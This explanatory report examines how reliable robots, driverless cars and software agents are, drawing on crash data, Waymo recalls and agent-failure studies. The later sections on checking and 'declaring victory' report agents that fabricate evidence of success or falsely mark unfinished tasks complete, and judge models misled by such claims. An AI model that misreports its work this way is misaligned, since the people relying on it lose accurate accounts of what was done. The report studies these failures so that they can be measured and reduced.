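The basic demonstrations came from a program that made small corrections at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. The cleaner ones came from a program that pushed the peg straight in. It failed about half the time, but the researchers kept only its successes. The robot learned more from the cleaner demonstrations, probably because the small corrections in the basic ones made it unclear from the picture what to do next.

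In a third task, rolling a ball to a target, more data hardly helped until the researchers enlarged the network. Scarce data therefore explains much of robots' failure in unfamiliar rooms, but near the limits of precision, a better camera or better examples can help more than additional practice. The experiments used one learning method and no real hardware. Friction and worn joints would probably limit real robots further.

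### Reliability of the leading systems

In results from July 2026, Xiaomi's model scored a record 57.4% on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, which shows that robots are still far from dependable. The results list single skills separately from sequences of skills, and some of the sequences did not appear in training.

| Model | Single skills | Familiar sequences | New sequences |
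|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 39.6% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| ABot-M0.6 (previous record) | 79.4% | 48.3% | 7.9% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 80.2% | 57.1% | 32.1% |

The failure rate on single skills fell from 60% with π0.5 to 20% with Xiaomi's model, but the previous record holder had already achieved almost all of that reduction. Xiaomi's model was four times as successful as the previous record holder on new sequences, so its advantage lies mostly in combining skills. On RoboDojo, a harder benchmark that also tests precision and memory, Xiaomi's model had the best result, with a success rate of only 13.9%.

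If failures are independent, a robot that succeeds at each skill 80.2% of the time would complete ten skills in a row only 11% of the time. To complete all ten nine times out of ten, it would need a success rate of about 99% per skill. Xu and colleagues consider even the step from 99% to 99.9% essential for factory assembly.

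## Self-driving cars: a forecast by stage and the crash record

Driverless taxis are robots that already work among the public, and US companies must report their crashes to the authorities. This makes it possible to check a forecast based on stages. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, sorted the causes of human crashes and estimated how many crashes would remain if every car drove itself. In 2026 it published a crash rate for real driverless cars.

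### The forecast, premise by premise

In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) used a crash survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The survey contains 5,471 crashes from 2005 to 2007, according to Mueller (2022), *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*. In each crash, somebody called emergency medical services and at least one vehicle needed towing. The researchers marked every driver-related factor that contributed to each crash.

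| Factor | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% with no other kind of factor |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or what another driver will do | 17% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrecting | 23% |
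| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, sleep | 10% |

The figures for predicting, planning and execution leave out crashes with an incapacitated driver. They also overlap, because one crash can have several factors. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Driver error is the final failure in 94% of crashes.
2. Self-driving cars will perceive hazards better than people do, and they can't be drunk, ill or asleep.
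3. This removes the crashes that involved only perception (23%) and those that involved incapacitation (10%).
4. Crashes with other factors could still happen if the cars predict, decide and manoeuvre as people do.
5. So 33% of crashes would disappear and 67% could remain, unless designers make the cars put safety before speed and convenience.

The 94% figure is less informative than it looks, because the final failure is seldom the only cause of a crash. In one of Mueller's examples, a car skidded on standing water and hit a pole. The record lists worn tyres as the immediate reason, and excessive speed and the wet road as associated factors. A count of final failures would miss the driver's part in this crash. The researchers avoided this problem by marking every factor.

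IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) acknowledges that the premise about perception requires perfect sensors and systems that never malfunction. The calculation also leaves out any new kinds of crash that automation might introduce.

However, the rule for removing crashes is too strict. If a driver was both distracted and speeding, the crash stays in the 67%, even though an attentive driver at the same speed might have braked in time. Perfect perception would therefore prevent at least the 23%, and probably more. The 33% is a minimum if the cars perceive as well as the argument assumes and cause no new crashes.

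Most of the disagreement was about whether the cars would make the same decisions as people. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of companies and advocacy groups, replied on the day IIHS published its forecast. According to Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study*, PAVE compared IIHS's assumption to saying "that a marble won't roll very far if it's not round". PAVE pointed out in its *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020) that developers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws. It therefore added the 38% of crashes that involved speeding (23%) or illegal manoeuvres (15%) to the 34% for perception and incapacitation, for a total of 72%.

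The 72% is somewhat too high. A driver can speed and make an illegal turn in the same crash, so the 38% may count some crashes twice. Some of those crashes also involved a bad forecast or a bad manoeuvre, which might have caused them even at a legal speed. But PAVE was right that these planning errors are unusual, because people who speed mostly know how to drive slower and choose not to. A developer can therefore remove the error with a rule, without a more capable model. IIHS worried that riders would want their cars to drive fast and that companies would agree to it.

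### Five seconds in Tempe

IIHS illustrated its argument with a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 45 mph with a human operator at the wheel. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did.

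| Seconds before impact | Classified her as | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Stationary, or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
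| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, starts to slow gently |

The software detected her early but never classified her as a pedestrian, which was a perception error. It also made a prediction error, because each time its classification of her changed, it discarded her earlier positions and so could not infer that she was steadily crossing the road.

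The car's response was also at fault. Uber had programmed the one-second pause to prevent hard braking at false alarms. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision, not to soften the impact. IIHS describes this as a failure to execute the right evasive manoeuvre. Under the definitions used here it is a planning error, because the car carried out its software's plan.

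A rough calculation suggests that the misclassification mattered most. Within the software's own braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, so it had to start braking just over two seconds before impact. By then the software had been tracking Herzberg for three seconds. A correct classification would probably have saved her. A prediction that kept her earlier positions might have too, and Uber made that change after the crash. When the pause began, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time.

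The probable cause, according to the NTSB, was that the operator failed to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. This was a failure of checking, which lies outside all four stages. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking without fully replacing it.

### Sixty-eight percent fewer crashes

The Tempe car was an early prototype. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared a later system, Waymo's driverless cars, with human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police.

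Crash reports for human drivers and driverless cars can't be compared directly, because people leave about half of all crashes unreported, while companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of 736 crashes from all companies qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these over about 50 million miles. At the human rate, they would have had about 200.

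| Comparison with human drivers | Difference per mile |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% |
| Los Angeles | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% |
| Austin (small sample) | +4% |
| Crashes with injuries | −81% |
| Single-vehicle crashes | −85% |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | −91% |
| Being hit from behind | −40% |

With 64 crashes, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 59% to 75% around the overall figure. The smaller gap in San Francisco may partly reflect inconsistent police reporting, according to Streetsblog SF (2026). The comparison may also be biased against Waymo, because it includes Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would report, but only the human crashes that people did report. Cruise had 50 qualifying crashes, but outsiders can't calculate crash rates for Cruise or Waymo's other competitors because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

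The forecast and the crash record measure different things, so the 68% doesn't show that PAVE was more accurate than the institute, even though it is close to PAVE's 72% and about twice the institute's 33%.

| | Forecast of 2020 | Record of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of human crashes that would not happen | Crashes per mile, relative to human drivers |
| Other traffic | All self-driving | Mostly human drivers |
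| Crashes included | Emergency medical call and a towed vehicle | Any that a reasonable person would report |
| Place and time | United States, 2005–2007 | Four cities, 2021–2024 |
| New errors by the cars | Left out | Included |

A self-driving car that makes no errors can still be hit by another vehicle. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless cars were rarely the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash, so some of Waymo's 64 crashes would probably not have happened if all the other cars had been self-driving too. New errors by self-driving cars would add crashes.

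Even if the figures were comparable, the result would be consistent with what both IIHS and PAVE said. IIHS forecast a reduction of a third only for cars that take the same risks as people, and said that cars designed for safety could do better. PAVE said that developers would build such cars, and Waymo may have done so.

The record also doesn't prove that safer decisions are why the cars crash less. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, contrasts the cars with human drivers who are impaired, drowsy or inattentive. When such a driver was also speeding, the 2020 calculation left the crash in the 67%, though constant attention might have prevented many of these crashes. The 91% drop in crashes into the vehicle ahead fits either explanation, since an attentive driver brakes sooner and a cautious one leaves more room. Simulating the same car with human speeds and following distances would help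 separate the two.

### Waymo's recalls, sorted by stage

The crash data end in 2024. Since then Waymo has recalled its software several times, and the filings describe faults that remained in a system with a good safety record.

| Recall filed | What the cars did | Stage | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on while its lights still flashed | Prediction and planning | Software update |
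| May 2026 | Detected possibly impassable flood water on a fast road, slowed but did not stop | Planning | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| July 2026 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Perception, planning or both | Software update |
| November 2026 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | Not yet clear | No freeway driving for now |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Possibly perception or memory | Software update |

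The school bus fault came from the interaction between prediction and planning. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend. The software began to classify cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and an existing feature, which had not caused this behaviour before, then made them move on. Waymo's research shows that forecasting improves with scale, but here a change to the forecasts exposed a bad priority in the planning. The remedy ranks staying stopped for the bus above keeping out of the way. IIHS had written about this choice between safety and convenience.

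In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations came after Waymo installed it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The original diagnosis may have been incomplete, and the update may not have been enough. But the faulty software was on the road for only about two months and the update for about a year, so the larger number of violations after the update does not show that the rate stayed the same.

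The errors in construction zones are harder to assign to a stage. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers six events in Phoenix in which cars failed to recognise signs for closed ramps, which is a perception error. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes this to the cars not recognising the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

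Waymo had updated every car by the end of June, but eleven more closed-lane events followed between October 1 and November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California then barred the cars from its freeways. Other companies may have similar trouble. In a July 2026 letter to developers of driverless cars, NHTSA described vehicles that drove into emergency scenes or failed to recognise flares, smoke and traffic cones.

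The hand-signal recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). If the car drove on because it could no longer detect the signal, its error resembles a web agent's failure to retain information from earlier pages.

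None of the five recalls describes a car that steered or braked differently from what its software commanded, so none of these faults is an execution error. But recalls don't show how often each type of fault occurs, and police and bystanders notice a car in a closed lane more easily than a slightly late turn of the wheel. The 2020 forecast could not have included most of these faults because it started from crashes that people cause, and attentive people seldom drive past a row of cones into a construction site.

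Waymo's interim remedy for floods and closed lanes is to keep its cars away from them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes weather-based restrictions and changes to the cars' maps. These measures can lower the error rate immediately, but they don't improve the cars' decisions when they meet deep water.

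## Checking and recovery: noticing that something went wrong

A software agent has an advantage over a car in deep water, because it can often look at what it has done and undo it. An error at any of the four stages does no lasting harm if the agent notices and repairs it. The fraction of errors that an agent repairs, called c in the section on execution in software, is therefore a product:

c = n × r

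Here n is the chance that the agent notices an error, and r is the chance that it then repairs it. An agent that notices half its errors and repairs 60% of those fixes only 30% of its errors overall.

Successful runs depend heavily on recovery from errors. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,794 agent runs on Terminal-Bench. In this benchmark, agents type commands to do jobs such as setting up a server, and automated tests check the result. The agents succeeded in 610 runs and recovered from at least one error in 71% of those. If each of those errors would have made the run fail if left uncorrected, agents that couldn't recover would have succeeded in about 10% of all runs instead of 34%.

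A checking error can make a run fail only if something else has already gone wrong, so an annotator can blame either the original mistake or the failure to catch it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) lists weak verification among five recurring problems in long computer tasks, and Dong and colleagues attributed 39.3% of genuine computer-use failures to checking and feedback. Many of those failures would count as planning or execution failures if annotators always blamed the first mistake.

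### How long an error stays hidden

For each of the 1,184 failed runs, Zhao and colleagues marked the decisive error, the point of no return (after which the agent never got back on course) and the first visible sign of trouble. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every run and made the final decision. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median point of no return at step 12 and the median first visible sign at step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

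In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. It built the whole site in the wrong folder and saw no error message until step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository.

The medians overstate how much time the agent usually had to repair its error. In 39% of the failed runs, the decisive error was also the point of no return, and the median gap between the two within a run was one step. In another 20%, the agent had more than ten steps to recover. The point of no return is also judged in hindsight. The agent did not recover after it, but a better agent might have. GPT-5 could have found its website in the wrong folder at step 10 and moved it.

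Signs of trouble appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). Agents responded to at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because only responses before the point of no return count, and in failed runs the first sign often came after it. The gap is still large enough to suggest that many agents see an error message and continue without responding to it.

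The causes of the decisive errors point the same way:

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Chose a reasonable strategy but carried it out badly | 8.8% |
| Met an obstacle outside its control | 8.8% |
| Misread a command's output | 4.4% |
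| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acted before basic verification | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

Unverified assumptions, contrary evidence and premature action add up to 38.5%, and all three are at least partly failures of checking. In a typical false assumption, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the message "sudo: not found", which means that the sudo program is missing, and concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder. It then created the folder somewhere else.

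Zhao and colleagues call five of these causes "epistemic" because the agent already had the information it needed or could easily have got it. These five (rows 1, 3, 6, 7 and 8 of the table) account for 57.9% of failures. Epistemic errors were the largest class for all 21 combinations of seven models and three scaffolds, but their share varied widely. The table gives the share and rate for five of the combinations.

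| Model and scaffold | Success | Epistemic errors: share of failures | Epistemic errors: rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 45% | 51% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Terminus 2 | 43% | 64% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Terminus 2 | 40% | 80% | 48% |
| Qwen3 Coder, OpenHands | 31% | 44% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MiniSWE | 19% | 57% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded more often than Qwen3 Coder but failed many more runs because of epistemic errors. Among models this close in ability, a higher success rate doesn't reliably mean fewer of these errors. All seven models are now old. The scaffold also matters, since Gemini's success rate rose from 19% to 40% when it used Terminus 2 instead of MiniSWE.

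Few agents stopped once a run could no longer succeed. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent mostly repaired the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26%, the agent fabricated evidence of success at some stage. Of these fabrications, 84% began at or after the point of no return, so a late claim of success is especially doubtful.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could detect failures in time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening steps of 600 runs and judged whether each was already lost. When it flagged a run as lost, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the lost runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no return.

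### Shares and rates in stronger models

Better models recover from some errors more often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the published version of METR's paper on time horizons, compares 31 failed runs by GPT-4 with 32 by o1. Repeating an action that had already failed was the cause about a sixth as often for o1 as for GPT-4. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes. But models remained weak on messier tasks, where feedback is less clear.

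A more recent comparison seems to show checking becoming the main weakness. Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CLI-Universe*, ran each of five models twice on the tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and GPT-5.4 assigned every failed run a single cause. They group the causes into three classes:

- **Execution:** disobeying the task's specification, repeating steps, or not recognising when to stop.
- **Coherence:** losing earlier information, drifting off the task, or acting against its own reasoning.
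- **Checking:** stopping too early, skipping or botching a check, or making one too shallow to find the error.

Their execution class is broader than execution as defined here, since an agent that disobeys the specification may simply have planned the wrong thing.

Checking accounted for 47% to 60% of failures in the four strong models. In CLI-Universe-32B, a smaller open model that the researchers had trained on terminal tasks, checking accounted for 27% of failures and execution for 44%, the largest share. *Meta-Task* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2026) reproduces official success rates that let us convert these shares to rates for three of the strong models, but not for the fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some entries below are ranges because Hua and colleagues do not state every share exactly.

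| Model | Failed runs | Checking: share | Checking: rate | Execution: share | Execution: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 35.3% | 57–60% | 20–21% | 23% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.1% | 56–60% | 21–22% | 16% | 6% |
| GLM-5 | 47.6% | 47–60% | 22–29% | 28–31% | 13–15% |
| CLI-Universe-32B | 66.6% | 27% | 18% | 44% | 29% |

Execution errors ended 29% of the small model's runs and 6% to 8% of the two best models' runs. Checking errors ended 18% of the small model's runs and 20% to 22% of the best models' runs. So the rate of checking errors has not fallen, even though the best models fail less often overall. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also lists slightly higher success rates for Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, but using those would lower the checking-error rates by only one or two points.

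The strong models may still be better at checking, because more of their runs reach that stage and can fail there. Among runs that did not fail for other reasons, checking errors ended 35% of the small model's runs and about 25% of those by GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6. This calculation assumes that checking comes last, and it suggests that checking has improved, though far less than execution. GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 each had only about 65 failed runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

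The result also depends on how researchers classify repetition, as it did in Dong and colleagues' audit. Repeated steps caused 23% of the small model's failures and at most 7% of any strong model's. Hua and colleagues count them as execution errors. If we count them as checking errors instead, checking errors would cause 33% of the small model's failures and at most 25% of either of the two best models', so they would be rarer in the best models after all.

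### Declaring victory

Another way to measure checking is to count how often an agent says it has finished when it hasn't. Pan and colleagues looked at 146 failures by their own terminal agent, which has the same base model as CLI-Universe-32B and a similar success rate (31.8%). In 117 of these failures (80.1%), the agent marked the task as complete. The evaluation ran each of the 89 tasks three times, so false claims ended about 44% of all runs. Only about 85 runs succeeded, so more than half of the agent's claims to have finished were wrong.

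Pan and colleagues attribute only 48 of the 117 cases to a flawed check. In one, the agent had written a filter to remove malicious code from web pages and tested it on five attacks of its own choosing. The filter stopped all five, but the official test used more than 400.

They attribute the other 69 to lost context. When a run grew too long, the scaffold replaced earlier parts of the record with a summary, and the agent forgot some of the requirements. One agent was designing short pieces of DNA, which it could write only with the letters A, T, C and G. After 11 rounds of summarising, it submitted a sequence containing "NNN". An agent can't check its work against a rule it no longer remembers, so better memory might prevent more of these false claims than more careful checking. The success rate was 54% in runs without summarising and 14% in runs with six or more rounds, though part of that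 difference is because harder tasks take longer.

Stronger models do better by this measure. GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 failed in only 35% and 37% of their runs. Even if every failure ended in a false claim, their rates would be below the 44% of runs in which Pan and colleagues' agent made one.

The two strong models also fail at checking in different ways. Overly shallow checks caused 36% of Opus 4.6's failures and 10% of GPT-5.3-Codex's. Missing or incorrect checks caused 20% of Opus's failures and 47% of GPT's, and GPT tended to skip the check altogether. An engineer can fix skipped checks by making the scaffold require them, but this does little for an agent whose checks are too shallow.

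*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agents investigating computer outages be unable to close an incident until a tool confirms, for instance, that the alert has cleared. Across 310 runs by three models, incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure, although the article also lists it among the errors that agents can survive. Other errors were clearly rarer in more capable models. The strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, made 2.6 kinds of error per failed run, compared with 5.3 for the weakest, GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini never lost track of the conversation, while GPT-OSS did in 24% of its runs.

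### From noticing to repairing

Xie and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters to recover from its own failures. They first had it imitate a stronger model that continued from the smaller model's failed runs and completed the tasks. They then used reinforcement learning. Whenever the model failed a task, the software could save the state of the computer. The model later resumed from that state, with the record of its failed attempt and a message that the attempt had failed. It made 16 separate attempts at a repair, and training reinforced the ones that passed the tests.

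Success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20.2% to 25.8% with imitation alone and to 34.8% with the full procedure. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which always starts from a fresh computer, reached 28.0%. Practice at recovery therefore accounts for a good part of the gain. Because the model learns from the message that something is wrong, this practice trains diagnosis and repair more directly than it trains noticing the problem.

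An AI judge, with people verifying its labels, then assessed how often the model recovered from five types of error. A recovery counted only if later output confirmed that the fix had worked. The model recovered most often from mistakes in using terminal commands. It recovered from at most 32% of errors in planning, implementation, checking or managing time. Command errors are probably easier to repair because the terminal usually prints an error message.

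If we use 32% as a rough value for c, recovery lengthens the tasks an agent can complete by a factor of about 1 / (1 − 0.32), or 1.5. The estimate may be slightly too low, because the judge counted a run as unrecovered if any harmful error of the given type remained, even when the agent had fixed others.

One of their examples shows that an agent can notice an error without fixing it. An agent had to make a web page that opens a pop-up by itself, even after a filter has removed suspicious code. It ran a test script with an instruction to print "SUCCESS" if the script finished without an error. The message appeared, but the script had never run the test. From this point, the model with ordinary training accepted the message and submitted the page. The model with recovery training eventually flagged the script's lack of output and opened the page in a real browser, where no pop-up appeared.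 The model's next version of the page didn't produce a pop-up either.

### A second model as judge

An engineer can give the record of an agent's run to another model to check, instead of relying on the agent to check its own work. *OSReward* tests how well models do this, using computer-use runs that people have already judged. The 27 models tested wrongly accepted failed runs about three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones, and the most common mistake for every model was accepting an incomplete task. The models rely heavily on the agent's own account (see the section on perception), so a confident false claim can easily mislead them.

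The table shows how four of the judges did on all 1,019 runs and on the 284 hardest. Human annotators had also disagreed about many of those 284.

| Judge | Failures caught, all runs | Successes accepted, all runs | Failures caught, hard runs | Successes accepted, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 96.8% | 17.2% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5 | 87.9% | 86.8% | 64.6% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 91.8% | 67.7% | 66.3% |
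| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.9% | 91.1% | 69.7% | 69.8% |

On the hard runs, GPT-5 was stricter than GPT-4o but no better at telling failure from success. It caught almost four times as many failures, but it also rejected more than half of the successes. The average of the two hard-run columns is 53.9% for GPT-4o and 53.8% for GPT-5, and guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better, averaging 67.0% and 69.7%.

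More thinking improved weak judges by a few points and the best ones hardly at all. A majority vote among the top three added about one point, because judges tend to be wrong about the same runs. At least one judge in the pool was right for 99% of the runs, but *OSReward* provides no way to tell which one.

### Work without a test

In all these studies, someone knows the right answer, even if the agent doesn't. For much other work, such as choosing a research project, no test exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals that an AI model had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. For each pair, a model has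 to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

Claude Fable 5, the best model, chose correctly between two proposals 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree with the benchmark 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which lead on other agent benchmarks, scored near chance. Fable 5's accuracy rose to 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different research questions. When both addressed the same question, models may have given too much weight to how well each proposal answered it.

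With so few pairs, each score has a margin of about ten percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss a modest improvement. It may also underrate models. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 did little thinking and couldn't search the web. Judging somebody else's proposal also differs from checking one's own finished work, where the agent can look at the results. Still, these scores show no sign of the steep progress that the same companies' models have made on tasks with automatic tests.

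## What scale, training and tools each remove

Models do much better on tasks with automatic tests than at judging research proposals, perhaps because developers can train a model directly against a test. To assess this explanation, we need to know which errors training removes that greater size or better tools do not. The most useful studies change only size, training or tools and keep the other two fixed.

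### Size and training on terminal tasks

CLI-Universe-32B, the terminal agent that often repeated its own steps, has two smaller versions. *CLI-Universe* gave Qwen3 models of three sizes the same training, on 6,000 recorded runs in which a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, completed terminal tasks and passed their tests. The table shows success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The last two rows are for models that other groups trained on their own collections of terminal tasks.

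| Terminal training | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| CLI-Universe | 10.9% | 23.0% | 33.4% |
| SkillSynth | 13.5% | 19.9% | 29.6% |
| Nemotron-Terminal | 13.0% | 20.2% | 27.4% |

Without terminal training, model size made almost no difference to the score. After training on CLI-Universe, the smallest model gained 8.4 points and the largest 30. The pattern was similar for the other two collections of training data, so it isn't specific to CLI-Universe.

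Although the first row is flat, the larger untrained models may have made fewer errors than the smallest while still failing nearly every task. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so these scores correspond to between two and four completed tasks. If a task takes 50 steps and every step has to be right, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 93% removes 30% of the errors but lifts the success rate only from 0.5% to 2.7%. Size did reduce errors in the running-sum experiment.

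Removing failed runs from the training data also raised the score, from 28.2% for a model trained on all 10,000 runs to 33.4% for one trained on only the 6,000 successful ones. Success rose by 62.5 points in data processing but not at all in video processing or games. The researchers did not classify the untrained models' failures, so we can't tell which kinds of error the training removed.

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) gives more detail about the errors themselves. Roig read 900 runs by three open models on ten office tasks involving files, data tables and databases. The models, which worked without extended thinking, were IBM's Granite 4 Small (32 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) and DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion). The table shows, for six of the tasks, how many of 30 runs each model completed.

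| Task | Granite | Maverick | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data file, two questions | 0 | 22 | 30 |
| Four data files, six questions | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Four data files, only one relevant | 2 | 21 | 30 |
| Database with four tables, one question | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Database with four tables, six questions | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| Database with six tables, one question | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| All ten tasks (out of 300) | 146 | 217 | 261 |

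Roig concludes that size alone doesn't predict reliability, and cites the second row, where Maverick barely beat a model less than a tenth of its size. But Maverick did much better than Granite across all ten tasks. Neither comparison isolates size, because the models come from different companies and were trained differently.

A better comparison is between DeepSeek V3.1 and its predecessor, V3, which has the same size and architecture. V3 scored 59.4% on the full benchmark and V3.1 scored 92.2%, so further training alone can remove most failures. Roig attributes the gain to reinforcement learning, but acknowledges that developers' secrecy about training makes it impossible to credit a specific method.

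The runs suggest that good training improves planning and checking. Granite failed every run with a single data file because it read the numbers and guessed the average, although it could have run a program. DeepSeek wrote a program every time. In 27 of its 30 runs with the four-table database and one question, it also looked up which region codes existed before filtering by region.

DeepSeek made one error about as often as the smaller models did. Three tables in the six-table database were irrelevant to the question. In all ten of its failures there, DeepSeek multiplied the order amounts by a price from one of those tables, although the amounts were already revenue and only needed to be added up. Granite and Maverick made the same mistake.

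### Imitation and reinforcement learning

"Training" can mean learning from examples or from rewards, and the two seem to remove different errors. *ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared them on simulated robot tasks from EMBODIEDBENCH, using a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The model first learned from recorded runs with added descriptions and reasoning, and from exercises such as filling in a missing action or locating an object. It was then trained with reinforcement learning.

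| Model | Household tasks | Manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0% | 0% |
| Prior examples only | 56.0% | 40.0% |
| Prior examples, then reinforcement learning | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 56.8% | 28.9% |

Reinforcement learning achieved nothing on its own, probably because it works by strengthening successful attempts and the original model never succeeded.

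The researchers also classified errors on about 200 tasks of kinds absent from the model's training. They counted wrong descriptions of the scene as perception errors, wrong inferences about the current situation or past actions as reasoning errors, and wrong future steps as planning errors. Learning from prior examples reduced all three, while reinforcement learning mainly reduced reasoning and planning errors. The scheme has no class for execution errors, so the results don't show whether either stage reduced clumsy movements.

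The difference may come from the content of the training. For the manipulation tasks, the first stage included accurate scene descriptions generated from the simulator's own data. Adding these descriptions to the recorded runs raised success on unfamiliar tasks from 7.3% to 22.9%, and adding written reasoning as well raised it only to 26.1%. Another possible explanation is that the researchers froze the part of the network that processes images during reinforcement learning on the household tasks. This is less likely, because they had also frozen it in the first stage, when perception errors fell.

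In the household tasks, the model was rewarded for completing tasks and subgoals and penalised for impossible actions, but not rewarded for describing a scene correctly. In the manipulation tasks, the reward included a bonus for accurate descriptions, and the researchers also trained the part of the model that processes images. But the success rate on unfamiliar tasks stayed at 41.7% when the researchers added the bonus to the basic reward for success, so rewarding a skill is not always enough to improve results.

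### Better instructions and different scaffolds

Engineers can remove some errors without training the model. When Roig added an instruction to check the database structure first, Granite's success on the single-question task rose from 13 of 30 runs to all 30. On the six-question version, DeepSeek sometimes could not find the company it had to report on and used one with a similar name. After Roig told it to check the database structure and to answer zero for any missing company, its success rate rose from 52.9% to 87.5%, with 240 runs of each prompt. Part of that gain comes from a clearer task, because the original request apparently didn't say what to report for a missing company.

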